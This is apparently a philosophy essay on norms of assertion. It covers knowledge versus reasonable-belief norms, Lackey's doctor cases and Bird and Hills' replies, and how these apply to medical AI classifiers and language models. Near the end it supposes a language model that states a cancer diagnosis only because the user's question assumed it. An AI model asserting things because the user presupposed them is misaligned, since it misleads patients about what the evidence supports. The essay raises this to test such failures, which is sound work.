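It sounds absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining," even though the sentence could easily be true. It also makes sense as part of a conditional: "If it is raining and I don't know it, I'll get soaked when I go out." Williamson's explanation is that a speaker needs knowledge to have the authority to assert the first half, and the second half denies that she has it. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, argues that by asserting the whole sentence, the speaker presents herself as knowing both halves. But nobody can know both, because if she knows that she doesn't know it is raining, then she doesn't know it is raining. A norm that requires justification rather than knowledge has more trouble explaining the absurdity, since a person could have good reason to believe both that it is raining and that she doesn't know it.

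Williamson also relies on the fact that hearers may ask "How do you know?" of almost anyone who asserts something, even if the speaker talked only about the weather and never mentioned knowledge. "Do you know that?" is a sharper challenge, and "You don't know that!" rejects the speaker's authority outright. If the speaker replies, "Oh, I don't, but it is raining," she has in effect said the absurd sentence "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." The rule that people should assert only what they know also explains why "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" are interchangeable, and why "I don't know" excuses a person from answering either.

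Jonathan Adler noticed a less familiar pattern. One player of a murder-mystery game says that either Miss Scarlett did it or the weapon was the wrench. Another replies that the wrench is too heavy for Miss Scarlett to have wielded. Everyone hears the reply as progress, because it leaves exactly one of the two options. But if the first player had merely thought her claim probable, the reply should count against it. Suppose she gave her claim a probability of 0.9, and gave 0.5 to Miss Scarlett having used the wrench. Ruling out that combination leaves 0.4 out of a remaining 0.5, so the probability of her claim drops to 0.8. Hearers don't react as if it had dropped, which suggests that they take an assertion to express knowledge and not just a belief that the claim is probable.

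Critics of the knowledge norm point out that nobody would criticise a speaker for saying something false on excellent evidence. Benton responds by citing experiments by John Turri and Peter Blouw. When participants read about someone who broke a rule by accident, roughly half denied that the person had broken it. When asked whether the person had *unintentionally* broken the rule, they agreed. People seem to deny the breach to avoid blaming someone who isn't at fault, so their leniency towards an unlucky speaker is weak evidence that the speaker met the norm.

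The discussion so far concerns whether knowledge is necessary for assertion, and Benton warns against inferring from it that knowledge is enough. If knowledge is the only epistemic rule of assertion, as Williamson thinks, then it is enough, because a speaker who knows has met the only epistemic requirement. Simion (2016), in *Assertion: Knowledge Is Enough*, argues that the characteristic epistemic purpose of assertion is to give hearers testimonial knowledge, and that a speaker who knows something needs no better support to pass it on. Her argument depends on that purpose, so if political speech exists to spread understanding, as Gordon holds, the same reasoning yields a stricter rule for politicians.

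### Doctors who rely on the laboratory

Bird and Hills defend Matilda without committing to the knowledge norm in their joint paper. They argue against the principle they find behind Lackey's verdict, which is that an expert may not assert something within her expertise if her knowledge of it is both second-hand and isolated.

In their first case, Mary is a general practitioner whose patient David still feels unwell after a viral infection. She orders blood tests to see whether the infection has cleared. The tests show something else, and she tells him that he has too few red blood cells and is anaemic. Mary is a medical expert, but she had no independent reason to suspect anaemia and is only reporting the laboratory's finding. Nothing seems wrong with what she says.

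Lackey could reply that Mary isn't enough of an expert for the principle to apply, because she couldn't have analysed the blood herself. That reply doesn't apply to Sarah, a haematologist who could have done the analysis. Her laboratory sends her only the result when the analysis is straightforward, and the underlying data when it is not. Staff can do the straightforward analyses very reliably, and Bird and Hills remark that an automated system increasingly does them. Jonathan's sample is straightforward, so Sarah receives only the result and tells him that he is anaemic. If the principle were right, she would have to repeat the analysis herself, even though she would reach the same answer every time.

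The case of Samira, another haematologist, counts against restricting the principle to people who speak *as* experts. While reading a list of results at work, she sees that her partner, Hillary, has pernicious anaemia, and she goes home and tells her. The restricted principle would let Samira say this as Hillary's partner but not as a haematologist, which is already odd. In a second version, Samira also reasons that she should be the one to break the news because she can answer questions about treatment. She now speaks in both roles, and Bird and Hills still see no epistemic fault.

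These cases count more against Lackey's principle than against Carter and Gordon's requirement that the speaker understand why the diagnosis was made. Anaemia is more or less a low red cell count, so the laboratory's report gives Mary and Sarah the reason for the diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. Matilda, by contrast, can't tell from a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer what the scan showed. Samira's case is a better test, because pernicious anaemia is a specific disease that a low count alone doesn't establish. But she is also the one readers are most likely to think of primarily as a partner.

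### Three witnesses and one sentence

Another of Lackey's cases, Expert Panellist, is about John Smith, a NASA manager who testifies to a US House committee on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Monitoring the shuttle was part of Smith's job, but he neglected it because of personal problems. He tells the committee flatly that an O-ring seal failed at lift-off, though his only basis is a co-worker's remark that morning. Lackey thinks the committee could rightly feel cheated. Bird and Hills accept that it might, then imagine two other experts saying the same sentence.

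Jada Jones is advising a committee on a new nuclear power plant design that uses O-rings. She recommends against them, and when a member asks for an example of a failure, she cites Challenger. She has never studied the disaster, but close colleagues have, and they told her that the O-rings were certainly to blame. She could have described failures she had investigated herself, but the explanation would have taken longer. Nobody would object to her answer, although her knowledge of the disaster is just as second-hand as Smith's.

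John Smythe is at the Challenger hearing only to listen when the intended witness, Sam Shah, falls ill. The chair calls on Smythe, who has the same expertise but has not studied the disaster. He repeats what Shah told him that morning. When the committee discovers this, he explains that he has watched Shah work on the question for weeks and that Shah never asserts anything without solid proof. The members may be disappointed that they can't learn more from Smythe, but he has not cheated them.

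Bird and Hills conclude that Smith's fault lies in his relationship with the committee. It had invited him in advance to apply his expertise to this question, and he didn't. For Jones the disaster was only a passing example, and Smythe had no time to prepare. Bird and Hills apply the same explanation to Derek's case. A patient who pays a specialist's fees may expect the specialist to do the work, just as a couple who hire a celebrity chef for their wedding may resent being sent a competent deputy. A patient of a national health service mainly wants the right answer. Bird and Hills speculate that they don't share Lackey's reaction because they are such patients themselves. A survey of patients in the two kinds of system could test this, but Bird and Hills don't report one.

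Their other explanation concerns whether the hearer knows that she knows. The committee chose Smith for his credentials, which are good evidence that he gets engineering questions right when he uses his engineering skill. If he uses it, the members learn the cause of the disaster and know that they have learned it. But his credentials don't show that he is a good judge of whom to believe, so if he merely repeats a co-worker's claim, the members may come to know the cause without knowing that they know it. People may be reacting to this loss when they fault Smith.

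Bird and Hills deny that the loss shows any breach of an expert's duty, because they think Jones and Smythe leave their hearers in the same position without doing anything wrong. The comparison holds for Jones but less well for Smythe, who supplies part of what was missing by telling the committee why Shah deserves trust. One could conclude from his case that an expert who relies on someone else's word should be ready to say whose word it is and how far it can be trusted. This would require much less than Lackey does, but more than knowing the answer.

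### The Awkward Conversation

Bird and Hills also try to show that Lackey's principle has absurd consequences. They assume a closure principle for assertion, under which a speaker who is entitled to assert one thing, and knows that it entails another, is entitled to assert the other. They then imagine that Matilda follows Lackey's principle. When Derek asks whether he has cancer, she answers that she is not in a position to tell him, because she didn't analyse the tests.

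Matilda can still tell Derek a good deal else. Nancy analysed the tests and says that they clearly indicate cancer, and Matilda knows from the hospital's routine monitoring that Nancy is very reliable. The principle doesn't stop Matilda from passing on statistics about colleagues, because they fall outside oncology. From these facts she can conclude that Nancy knows Derek has cancer. She also needn't be an oncologist to point out that whatever a person knows is true. Matilda may therefore assert "Nancy knows you have cancer" and "If Nancy knows you have cancer, you have cancer", but not "You have cancer", which follows from them.

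Lackey could give up the closure principle, but she would then have to defend a doctor who states the premises and withholds what follows from them. She could also forbid Matilda to say that Nancy *knows*. Bird and Hills predict that a ban on everything that entails the diagnosis would produce new paradoxes, but they don't derive one, and the ban is less strange than they suggest. A doctor who says "Nancy knows you have cancer" has told her patient that he has cancer, and she will face the same questions as if she had said it outright. But "Nancy concluded that you have cancer" only reports a verdict without endorsing it, and it doesn't entail the diagnosis, since Nancy could be wrong. To answer the Awkward Conversation, Lackey therefore has to draw her line between reporting a verdict and endorsing it, which she can do without contradiction.

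### The division of labour in science

Bird and Hills argue mainly from how science works. During the COVID-19 pandemic Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, gave televised briefings on deaths, new variants and vaccine trials. He spoke as an expert epidemiologist, but he had helped to analyse only a very small part of the data. Anthony Fauci did a similar job in the United States. Both men received plenty of criticism, but never for repeating what colleagues had found.

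Their more careful example is Fabiola, a senior physicist who wants to settle some question *q*. She realises she could do this by showing *p* and showing that if *p*, then *q*. She gives *p* to a team of experimenters and the link from *p* to *q* to a team of mathematicians. The experimenters report that they had to invent new techniques, have verified them, and are certain of *p*. The mathematicians report that their proof involved many sub-proofs, which separate groups checked. Fabiola announces *p*, the link and *q*. She could have gone through her teams' work herself, but it would have taken weeks and she would probably have been less reliable than they were. If Lackey is right, Fabiola may not assert *p* or the link. Then either she may assert *q* but not state her grounds for it, or she may not assert *q* either. In the second case, journals should not publish much of what they now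 publish, including reviews that pool other people's studies.

Lackey might say that scientists sometimes accept a lower epistemic standard for the sake of speed. Bird and Hills reply that dividing the work is the epistemically rational choice, because it produces better-supported results than any one person could. An expert's training also comes largely from textbooks and lectures, so much of her expertise is second-hand knowledge too.

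This is a strong argument against any general ban on experts asserting what they know only second-hand. But Fabiola's knowledge may not be as isolated as Matilda's, because she divided the problem, chose the people and can say what sort of experiment supports *p*. Carter and Gordon let the required familiarity vary with the speaker's role, and a project leader may well have enough. Textbook authors are a harder case for their view, because they state thousands of results whose basis they have never examined.

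Bird and Hills limit their conclusion to medicine and science, but they expect knowledge to be enough wherever dividing epistemic work is valuable. This leaves open whether it is enough in ethics and aesthetics, on which they disagree.

### Three other ways to defend Matilda's principle

Lackey's argument works only if Matilda knows the diagnosis, and Anderson denies that she does. He points to her inability to answer Derek's questions and appeals to two theories of knowledge. John Greco holds that a person knows something only if she deserves credit for getting it right, and here the credit belongs to Nancy, who used her eyes and her training, while Matilda only listened. Edward Craig holds that we call people knowers to identify good informants, and Derek could do little with what Matilda told him. Anderson traces the mistake to a simple form of reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is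 true belief from a reliable process. This theory counts Matilda as a knower because Nancy is reliable, and he thinks that result is wrong.

This defence creates a serious problem for Anderson's allies. If Matilda lacks knowledge because the credit is Nancy's, then Sarah doesn't know that Jonathan is anaemic and Fabiola doesn't know *p*. The knowledge norm would then forbid the assertions that Bird and Hills set out to protect. Anderson's more modest position, that Matilda doesn't *clearly* know, is easier to accept. It would weaken the Doctor case but wouldn't settle what Matilda may say.

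Bird and Hills list Simion alongside Anderson as someone who denies that Matilda knows, but Simion writes in her paper that Nancy's word seems good enough for knowledge. She argues that Matilda shouldn't tell Derek because she has too little support for news this serious, not because the news is second-hand. She varies the case to show this. If Nancy adds only that the ultrasound shows a grey shadow on the pancreas, Matilda's knowledge is less isolated, but she still shouldn't tell Derek. Two blood tests that Matilda read herself would hardly be enough either. But if the one-line report comes from Dr Jones, the chief physician of the ward, Simion thinks Matilda may surely pass it on. The first two variations are convincing. The third is less so, because Derek would still hear the news from a doctor who can't tell him what the scan showed.

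Simion treats verdicts of taste separately. Someone who says that the food at a restaurant is exquisite normally suggests that she has eaten there and liked it. If she only has a friend's word, she conveys something she doesn't know. The fault in her assertion then supports the claim that knowledge is necessary and doesn't count against the claim that it is sufficient. Simion says the same of Josie, who praised a student's writing without having read any. Readers expect a recommendation letter to give the writer's own judgment, so Josie can't easily cancel the suggestion that she is giving hers.

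Benton thinks that Lackey's cases are too unstable to support either side. Derek may want the opinion of any competent oncologist, or only Matilda's. Nancy is a student in Lackey's first version and a fellow oncologist in the later one. If Derek wants any oncologist's opinion and Nancy is an oncologist, there is nothing wrong with Matilda's statement. In every other combination, Matilda misleads Derek about whose opinion he is getting, and readers may mistake this for a defect in her knowledge. Benton also finds a tension with Lackey's earlier work, in which she approves of a paediatrician who tells parents what the evidence shows about vaccines although grief has made him stop believing it. If he may assert what he no longer believes, it would be surprising if Matilda could not assert what she knows.

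In *Assertion, Uniqueness and Epistemic Hypocrisy*, Carter says that Benton's criticism has made him less confident in the Doctor case, which he and Gordon had used to argue for an understanding norm. He still thinks that knowledge is sometimes not enough, and looks for a case that doesn't depend on what people expect from experts.

### High stakes, hypocrisy and the role of the expert

Jessica Brown's best-known case against the view that knowledge is enough for assertion involves a friend rather than an expert. A man whose wife is having an affair learns that his friend has known for weeks, and asks why he said nothing. The friend admits that he knew, but says it would have been wrong to speak before he was absolutely sure, given the damage it would do to the marriage. The friend seems to be right. Since more evidence would have made it proper to speak, Brown concludes that he lacked the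 epistemic standing to speak.

Simion replies that a norm can concern evidence without being an epistemic norm, because she classifies norms by their goals. A traffic rule allows drivers to go at 50 kilometres an hour in the city. If a child in the back seat feels sick at that speed, the driver ought to slow down, but that duty is moral, even though it is about speed. Likewise, "Don't jump in the lake unless you know how to swim" mentions knowledge, but its goal is to keep people alive. The friend waited to spare a marriage, which is a moral or practical goal, so he could have met the epistemic norm and still been right to keep quiet. Simion adds Aidan McGlynn's observation that saying the wife *might* be having an affair would have been no better, although the friend had ample evidence for that.

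DeRose, a contextualist, thinks the standard for counting as "knowing" something rises and falls with the context. He can therefore also reply that the friend no longer counts as knowing once a marriage is at risk. *Assertion, Knowledge, and Invariant Standards* resists this reply and keeps the standard for knowledge fixed and low. It holds that saying someone "knows" can sound false in such settings only because it would suggest something false. Simion's reply has the advantage of not depending on how this dispute turns out.

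In Carter's own case, Irene has a child at home and wants to adopt a husky. Her friend Nina tells her that a dog called Nymeria is safe around children, which Nina has heard from the adoption agency, and Irene adopts it. Nina would like a husky too. In one version, she would have adopted Nymeria on the same evidence but couldn't afford the fee. In the other, she could afford it but considers the agency's word too weak for her to act on. Carter calls her assertion in the second version *epistemically hypocritical* because she expects Irene to rely on a claim that she wouldn't rely on herself without better evidence. To challenge the view that knowledge is enough, he strengthens Nina's evidence until she knows that the dog is safe but would still want more evidence before adopting it. He proposes that a speaker should assert only what she accepts on grounds she would act on.

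Irene does have a complaint. Carter says that it is epistemic because better evidence would have removed it, but Simion rejected this inference in Brown's case. Nina's assertion could also satisfy Carter's rule without more evidence if she became less cautious overnight, and Irene would be no better informed. Nina hid her doubt from Irene, and she could have put that right by mentioning it. Carter doesn't present his rule as a complete account. His character Joe tells a friend on the blood thinner warfarin that drinking is perfectly safe, and Joe would drink in the friend's place. Joe isn't being hypocritical, but he still shouldn't have said it. Carter infers that different epistemic rules apply to different assertions.

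According to Bird and Hills, Joshua DiPaolo (2022) derives Lackey's principle from a broader norm that anyone who speaks as an expert should have knowledge grounded in her expertise. If "grounded" means that the expert worked out the answer herself, Jones violates the norm with her example and Fabiola with her announcement. If it also covers using her expertise to decide whom to trust, both comply, and Bird and Hills themselves count judicious trust as part of expertise. But Matilda may then comply too, since an experienced oncologist is better placed than most people to judge whether Nancy can read a scan. DiPaolo's norm needs a reading that distinguishes Matilda from Fabiola, and neither of these does.

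### What the view would ask of a machine

On this view, a machine that knows a conclusion may assert it without explaining it. Simion, writing about people, points out that she knows Berlin is the capital of Germany but has no idea how she learned it, and that it would be absurd to forbid her to say so when the stakes are high. By the same reasoning, a classifier could return "pancreatic cancer" and nothing else, provided it knew that the patient had the disease. Whether a machine can know anything is a separate question.

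The argument from the division of labour is the easiest to apply to AI systems, because Bird and Hills already allow for an automated link. If a machine analyses Jonathan's blood, Sarah can still tell him that he is anaemic. This works because the laboratory sends her the bare result only when the sample is easy to interpret, and refers the others to her. A machine could take over the staff's part if it also recognised the difficult samples, but not if it returned a confident label for every sample, however unusual. Fabiola's mathematicians compare their proof to Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, which relied on a computer to check many cases. Mathematicians state that theorem without qualification.

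In both examples a person, rather than the machine, makes the assertion. Some of the arguments are weaker when the machine itself is the speaker. The Awkward Conversation depends on the step from "Nancy knows" to "it is true". A language model that says "The classifier flagged your scan, and it is right in 95 per cent of such cases" has not said anything that entails that the patient has cancer, so it can decline to add "You have cancer" without absurdity. The closure principle would require the flat diagnosis only if the model could also assert that the classifier knows the patient has cancer. Carter's charge of hypocrisy applies only to a speaker that acts on its own conclusions, which a scan classifier never does. The charge might apply to a language model that carries out tasks for its user, if it called a piece of software safe but would run further checks before installing that software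 itself.

Part of the evidence for the knowledge norm is that "How do you know?" is an appropriate response to an assertion. The question is awkward for a machine that has no reasons to give. Benton says that a conversation proceeds as if the claim stands only if the speaker can defend her knowledge of it. But the question can also be a request for a source, which a speaker could answer with "My colleague read the scan." A developer could similarly have a system reply with its test results, though a patient might reasonably ask how those results apply to him.

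Bird and Hills's point about knowing that one knows also applies to machines, and some machines are better placed than others. A hospital can test a classifier on thousands of scans with recorded outcomes, which gives its staff evidence about the ability that the classifier uses. Those tests would be no evidence about a language model that repeats whatever diagnosis it finds in the patient's file. Such a model is in Smith's position, because its reliability depends on how well it chooses its sources, and nobody has tested that. Smythe could vouch for Shah because he had watched him work for weeks. A language model that receives only a label has not seen the classifier's past results, so its developers would have to give it that record before it could tell a patient how reliable the label is.

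## The view that reliable or reasonable grounds are enough

A scan classifier with an excellent record will sometimes report that a healthy patient has pancreatic cancer. Under the knowledge norm, that assertion is improper because it is false. Some philosophers think this norm is too strict. They hold that a speaker needs only good support for a claim, even though well-supported claims are sometimes false. Their examples are about people, but philosophers of medicine and computing have defended a similar standard for software whose workings nobody can follow.

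### Norms weaker than knowledge

Lackey's Doctor case suggests that knowledge is sometimes not enough for assertion, but she had argued in 2007 that a speaker does not always need it. Under her reasonable-to-believe norm, as set out in *Unreasonable Selflessness* (Borges and Medeiros, 2016), a speaker should assert a claim only if (i) it is reasonable for her to believe it, and (ii) she asserts it at least partly because it is reasonable for her to believe.

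Under the first clause, a claim is reasonable for a speaker to believe if her evidence would justify believing it, whether or not she does believe it. Her confidence is not enough, because the evidence must make the claim likely to be true. Lackey also requires the speaker to have as much justification as someone who knows the claim. Her norm therefore drops the other conditions on knowledge (truth, belief and the absence of luck) but still demands strong support.

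The second clause excludes speakers who have good evidence but aren't responding to it. A car salesman who has read tests showing that a model is safe still breaks Lackey's norm if he calls it safe only because he earns a commission.

Igor Douven's rational credibility norm says that a speaker should assert only what it is rational for her to believe. As Simion reconstructs his argument in *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility*, Douven starts from what he calls the zeroth law of rationality, that you should do only what it is rational for you to do. It follows that you should assert only what it is rational for you to assert. He adds that believing is asserting to oneself, so whatever it is rational for you to assert, it is also rational for you to believe. Douven thinks that his norm and the knowledge norm explain ordinary conversation about equally well, and he prefers his own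 because it follows from a principle that everyone already accepts.

Simion objects that Douven's argument doesn't say what makes a belief rational. Williamson thinks it is rational to believe only what one knows, and adding that premise to Douven's argument yields the knowledge norm. Simion also mentions a case of Kelp's, in which someone offers you a million true beliefs for asserting that two plus two equals five. If your goal is to have many true beliefs and few false ones, accepting looks rational, though you have no reason to believe the assertion. Simion's first objection seems decisive against the derivation. It doesn't show that Douven's norm is wrong, but Douven then has to support the norm with examples, as defenders of other norms do.

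Kvanvig (2009), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, argues that any epistemic rules that govern assertion concern justification rather than knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his norm as requiring the speaker to actually hold a justified belief, whereas Lackey requires only that the belief would be reasonable. This difference matters for a machine that may have no beliefs.

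### When a well-supported assertion is false

Suppose a radiologist sees a mass with every sign of a tumour and tells the patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The surgeon then finds a benign inflammation that looks the same on a scan. All three norms permit the radiologist's assertion, and this seems to count in their favour, since nobody could reasonably have asked more of her.

Defenders of the knowledge norm reply, as DeRose did about the stopped clock, that the speaker's assertion was improper but excusable, and that a person needs an excuse only if she has broken a rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Lackey, Gerken and Kvanvig object that this reply relies on too many senses of "proper" or is too general. Others call it ad hoc. Simion tries to answer that charge by deriving the excuse from norms that govern action in general, not just assertion.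 But she claims only that both norms explain equally well why the speaker is blameless.

She thinks that the way people talk breaks the tie. Douven can explain why hearers ask "How do you know?" People usually know what they assert, so hearers have come to expect it. He has more trouble explaining why "It is Wednesday, but I don't know that it is Wednesday" sounds odd, and in 2006 he conceded that the knowledge norm explains this better. Defenders of the weaker norms must also explain what is wrong with a false assertion, because something seems wrong with it even when nobody is at fault.

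Appealing to excuses doesn't help much with a classifier's false positives, because it isn't clear that blaming or excusing a classifier makes sense. Under the weaker norms, a false positive breaks no rule if it had strong enough support. A separate problem is whether a classifier's record over many patients can give that much support to a claim about one of them.

### The creationist teacher

In Lackey's main example of a proper assertion without knowledge, the assertion is true. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher and devout Christian, has believed in creationism since early childhood. She admits that she holds this belief on faith, against overwhelming scientific evidence. She doesn't think she should impose her religion on her pupils, and she sees it as her duty to teach what the evidence best supports. So she tells them that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she does not believe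 it.

Most philosophers who discuss the case agree that Stella does nothing wrong. Lackey calls what she does a selfless assertion. Her assertion satisfies both clauses of the reasonable-to-believe norm, because she has excellent evidence for the claim and asserts it for that reason. But if knowledge requires belief, she doesn't know what she asserts, so the knowledge norm is false. The case counts equally against Kvanvig's norm. Lackey concludes that the propriety of an assertion shouldn't be made to depend on what the speaker believes.

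John Turri has questioned whether Stella lacks the belief. In his experiments, people who read similar stories mostly said that the speaker believed what she asserted, even when the story said that she didn't. Tebben replies in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm* that these readers rejected part of the example, so their verdicts don't bear on it. Turri also suggests that Stella speaks for the school, as a copywriter speaks for a toothpaste company, and makes no assertion of her own. Tebben responds with the case of Bruno, whose depression makes him believe that he faces a life of frustration and sorrow. Bruno knows that this belief comes from his illness. He considers his loving family and stable job and, trying to be truthful, tells his wife that he has a happy future. He speaks only for himself, and his assertion seems as proper as Stella's.

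Borges and Medeiros raise a different problem. Stella could also truthfully say that she doesn't believe in human evolution. If she may assert each claim, it seems she may assert both together: "Humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but I don't believe they did." Lackey accepts this, and says the sentence sounds odd only because it would mislead the class. Borges and Medeiros reply that Stella could never reasonably believe it. They count her creationism as part of her evidence, but Lackey can reject that, since Stella holds it on faith. Their conclusion also follows from a simpler argument. If Stella came to believe the whole sentence, she would believe that humans evolved, which would make its second half false.

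Lackey therefore seems to be wrong about the combined sentence. This doesn't necessarily count against what Stella tells her pupils, because two proper assertions don't always make a proper conjunction. Borges and Medeiros themselves give the example of a party host who may say of each of 150 confirmed guests that he or she will come, but should not say that all 150 will.

Some defenders of a close link between assertion and knowledge accept that Stella's assertion is proper and change their theory to fit it. Tebben argues that knowledge requires commitment to a claim rather than belief in it, in which case Stella does know that humans evolved. Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, proposes that a speaker needs only to be in a position to know. For example, a hypochondriac may be unable to believe that he doesn't have the flu, even though his tests are all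 clear and his doctor tells him he is healthy. He is still in a position to know it, because someone with a different psychology could know it in his situation. Unlike Lackey's norm, Willard-Kyle's requires the assertion to be true. The teacher case is therefore stronger evidence that proper assertion doesn't require belief than that it doesn't require knowledge.

If proper assertion doesn't require belief, we can ask whether an AI system's statements are proper without first settling whether it believes anything. Stella, however, understands the evidence for evolution and knows that believing in evolution would be reasonable, and Lackey includes this awareness in her description of selfless assertion. The case therefore shows that a speaker who understands the evidence can assert a claim properly without believing it, but a classifier may lack both the understanding and the belief.

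Lackey's second clause is also a useful test for language models. Suppose a patient's file contains ample evidence of pancreatic cancer, but a model gives that diagnosis only because the user's question assumed it. The model might satisfy the first clause, but it would fail the second because the evidence played no part in producing the statement. Developers could check for this by changing the question and leaving the file as it is.

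### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the counterpart of these norms for opaque systems. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They based it on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. For example, a person is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers usually gives the right answer. Similarly, researchers are justified in believing the results of a simulation if it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

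Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning, holding that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one that tends to produce true outputs. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the theory as frequentist, meaning it measures reliability by how often a process has succeeded. Durán prefers to speak of a propensity to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, so on his reading a run of lucky successes does not make a system reliable.

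Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán looks for what he calls reliability indicators, which he sorts into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes low error rates, tests on data unlike the training data, and the use of methods that have worked before. Indicators can also count against a system, as with Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to catch a software failure.

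The second type of indicator is a connection with established science. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system drew on accepted relationships between genes, diseases and drugs, and experts in several fields contributed to it. Durán then imagines a version that picks the same drug by analysing data without this background. He thinks researchers would not be justified in accepting its suggestion at face value, though they could accept it after clinical trials.

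The third type is scrutiny by a wider community. After the team behind BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The team largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory work supported the original proposal. The debate helped to establish for which patients the system's suggestion was reliable.

None of these indicators requires anyone to trace how the algorithm reached a particular output. Durán compares this to relying on a microscope, which we do because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, trained people use it, and other scientists can accept or reject what they report. Durán and Jongsma added in 2021 that looking inside an algorithm may only move the problem to the tool used to look inside. Theunissen and Browning (2022) explain in *Putting explainable AI in context* that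 this tool is often opaque too, because engineers commonly build a second machine learning system to interpret the first. This is a good argument against relying on such tools without testing them, but it has less force against a model simple enough for a doctor to read directly.

Durán denies that accuracy alone is enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, on which guessing scores 0.5. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so memorisation alone did not produce the original result. Durán still thinks the network's output does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the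 network has no connection with anything researchers have learned about crime.

The verdict is plausible, but a reliabilist may not be able to reach it. If reliability is a tendency to give true outputs, a network with this tendency would be reliable however little criminology went into it. Durán could say that the missing science is evidence that the network would fail on new faces, and he does wonder whether it would stay accurate on a larger and more diverse set of photographs. Or he could say that the connection with science is a further requirement, which is closer to his remark that technical performance is necessary but not sufficient. His theory would then require something like reasons, although the developers may be the ones who have them.

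### Explanation or validation in medicine

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) compares two views of when a clinician may use the output of an opaque system. The Explanation View requires an explanation that enables the clinician to understand why the system produced that output. The Validation View requires only that the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. The views conflict when a well-tested system comes without an explanation.

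In a well-known argument for validation, Alex John London says that medicine's knowledge of causes is often fragmentary, so it is more important to test carefully whether something works than to explain how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although researchers still can't explain its effect. London thinks patients suffer if doctors insist on explanations first.

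Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium still knows why she chose it for this patient. She knows that his moods are unstable, what sort of people took part in the trials and how often the treatment succeeded. When an opaque system recommends a treatment, she doesn't know which facts about the patient weighed heavily in the recommendation. Carter and Gordon similarly distinguished the causes of Derek's cancer from the reasons for his diagnosis. London's examples show that medicine can manage without causal explanations, but almost nobody in the assertion debate requires a speaker to have those.

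Chan's reply is less convincing against a thoroughly tested diagnostic classifier. Its developers can tell the doctor which patients they tested it on and how often it was right, and much of what she knows about lithium is of the same kind. But she can't tell whether the classifier gave this scan a high score for a bad reason. Chan would let her use an opaque system if she can confirm its conclusion independently, or if the patient's prospects are so poor that there is little to lose. Chan also appeals to care, since a doctor who can explain an upsetting diagnosis may help the patient to accept it and start treatment. That is a reason to have an explanation ready, but it doesn't show that an unexplained diagnosis lacks support.

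Holm bases his case for explanations on the ideal of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the evidence together. He borrows an example in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and the system's accuracy, but not why this option is more likely to succeed than the others. Holm thinks validation isn't enough here, though he allows that in some other cases a doctor may be justified in deferring to a system simply because it is accurate. Funer (2022), in *Accuracy and Interpretability*, similarly holds that accuracy is enough for some clinical decisions, but that those involving value judgments require more insight into how the result arose.

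Holm's argument is much stronger against an AI system's recommendation ("You should have both breasts removed") than against its diagnosis ("You have breast cancer"), because the best treatment depends partly on what the patient values, while a diagnosis is mainly a claim of fact. A defender of the reliable-grounds view could accept a stricter rule for recommendations and still hold that reliable grounds are enough for diagnoses.

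### Whose grounds they are

Durán's definition covers only when a *person* is justified in believing an algorithm's output, so extending it to when the algorithm is well placed to assert something is an inference. The obvious difficulty is that the evidence of reliability seems to belong to the developers. They know how they chose the data and how the tests went, while the classifier receives only a scan.

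A reliabilist can reply that having good grounds is different from having evidence that they are good. Peter's counting justifies his belief even if only his teacher has checked how often he gets his sums right. Likewise, the classifier runs the reliable process, although the developers have the evidence that it is reliable. If a speaker needs only a reliable process, the classifier meets that requirement.

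Lackey's norm is harder for a classifier to satisfy, because it concerns what is reasonable to believe on the speaker's own evidence. REDMOD found early cancers on scans where radiologists saw no tumour, so the scan alone seems unlikely to make it reasonable for anyone to believe that the patient has cancer. The scan together with REDMOD's output and test record might do so, but the test record is not part of REDMOD's evidence. Willard-Kyle leaves room for a different answer, because he does not settle whether a speaker's position includes her abilities as well as her evidence. If abilities count, REDMOD's may be enough.

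People who have reliable grounds usually have reasonable grounds too, and vice versa, but a machine can have one without the other. A language model that receives a classifier's result along with the classifier's test record might have reasonable grounds for a diagnosis without having processed the scan. One could also say that the hospital is the real speaker, since its staff have both the classifier and the evidence about it. Whether that is right depends on who makes an assertion when software prints a sentence.

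### A new hospital or a different population

A system's success in one place may be weak evidence that it will succeed in another. Durán accepts this and says that a system may be only locally reliable. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgment of local clinicians. This disagreement is limited evidence that Watson was wrong, because the clinicians could have been wrong or followed different national practices. But it does show that the American results were not enough to establish how well the system would serve patients elsewhere.

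A Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease gives a clearer example. Theunissen and Browning report that its developers trained it on sharp, centred and well-lit images, and that it was about 90 per cent accurate. In clinics, many images were blurred, dark or off centre, and the system performed much worse or couldn't read them at all. A system that guesses from a blurred image may state a diagnosis without adequate grounds. It avoids this if it rejects the image, because it then asserts nothing.

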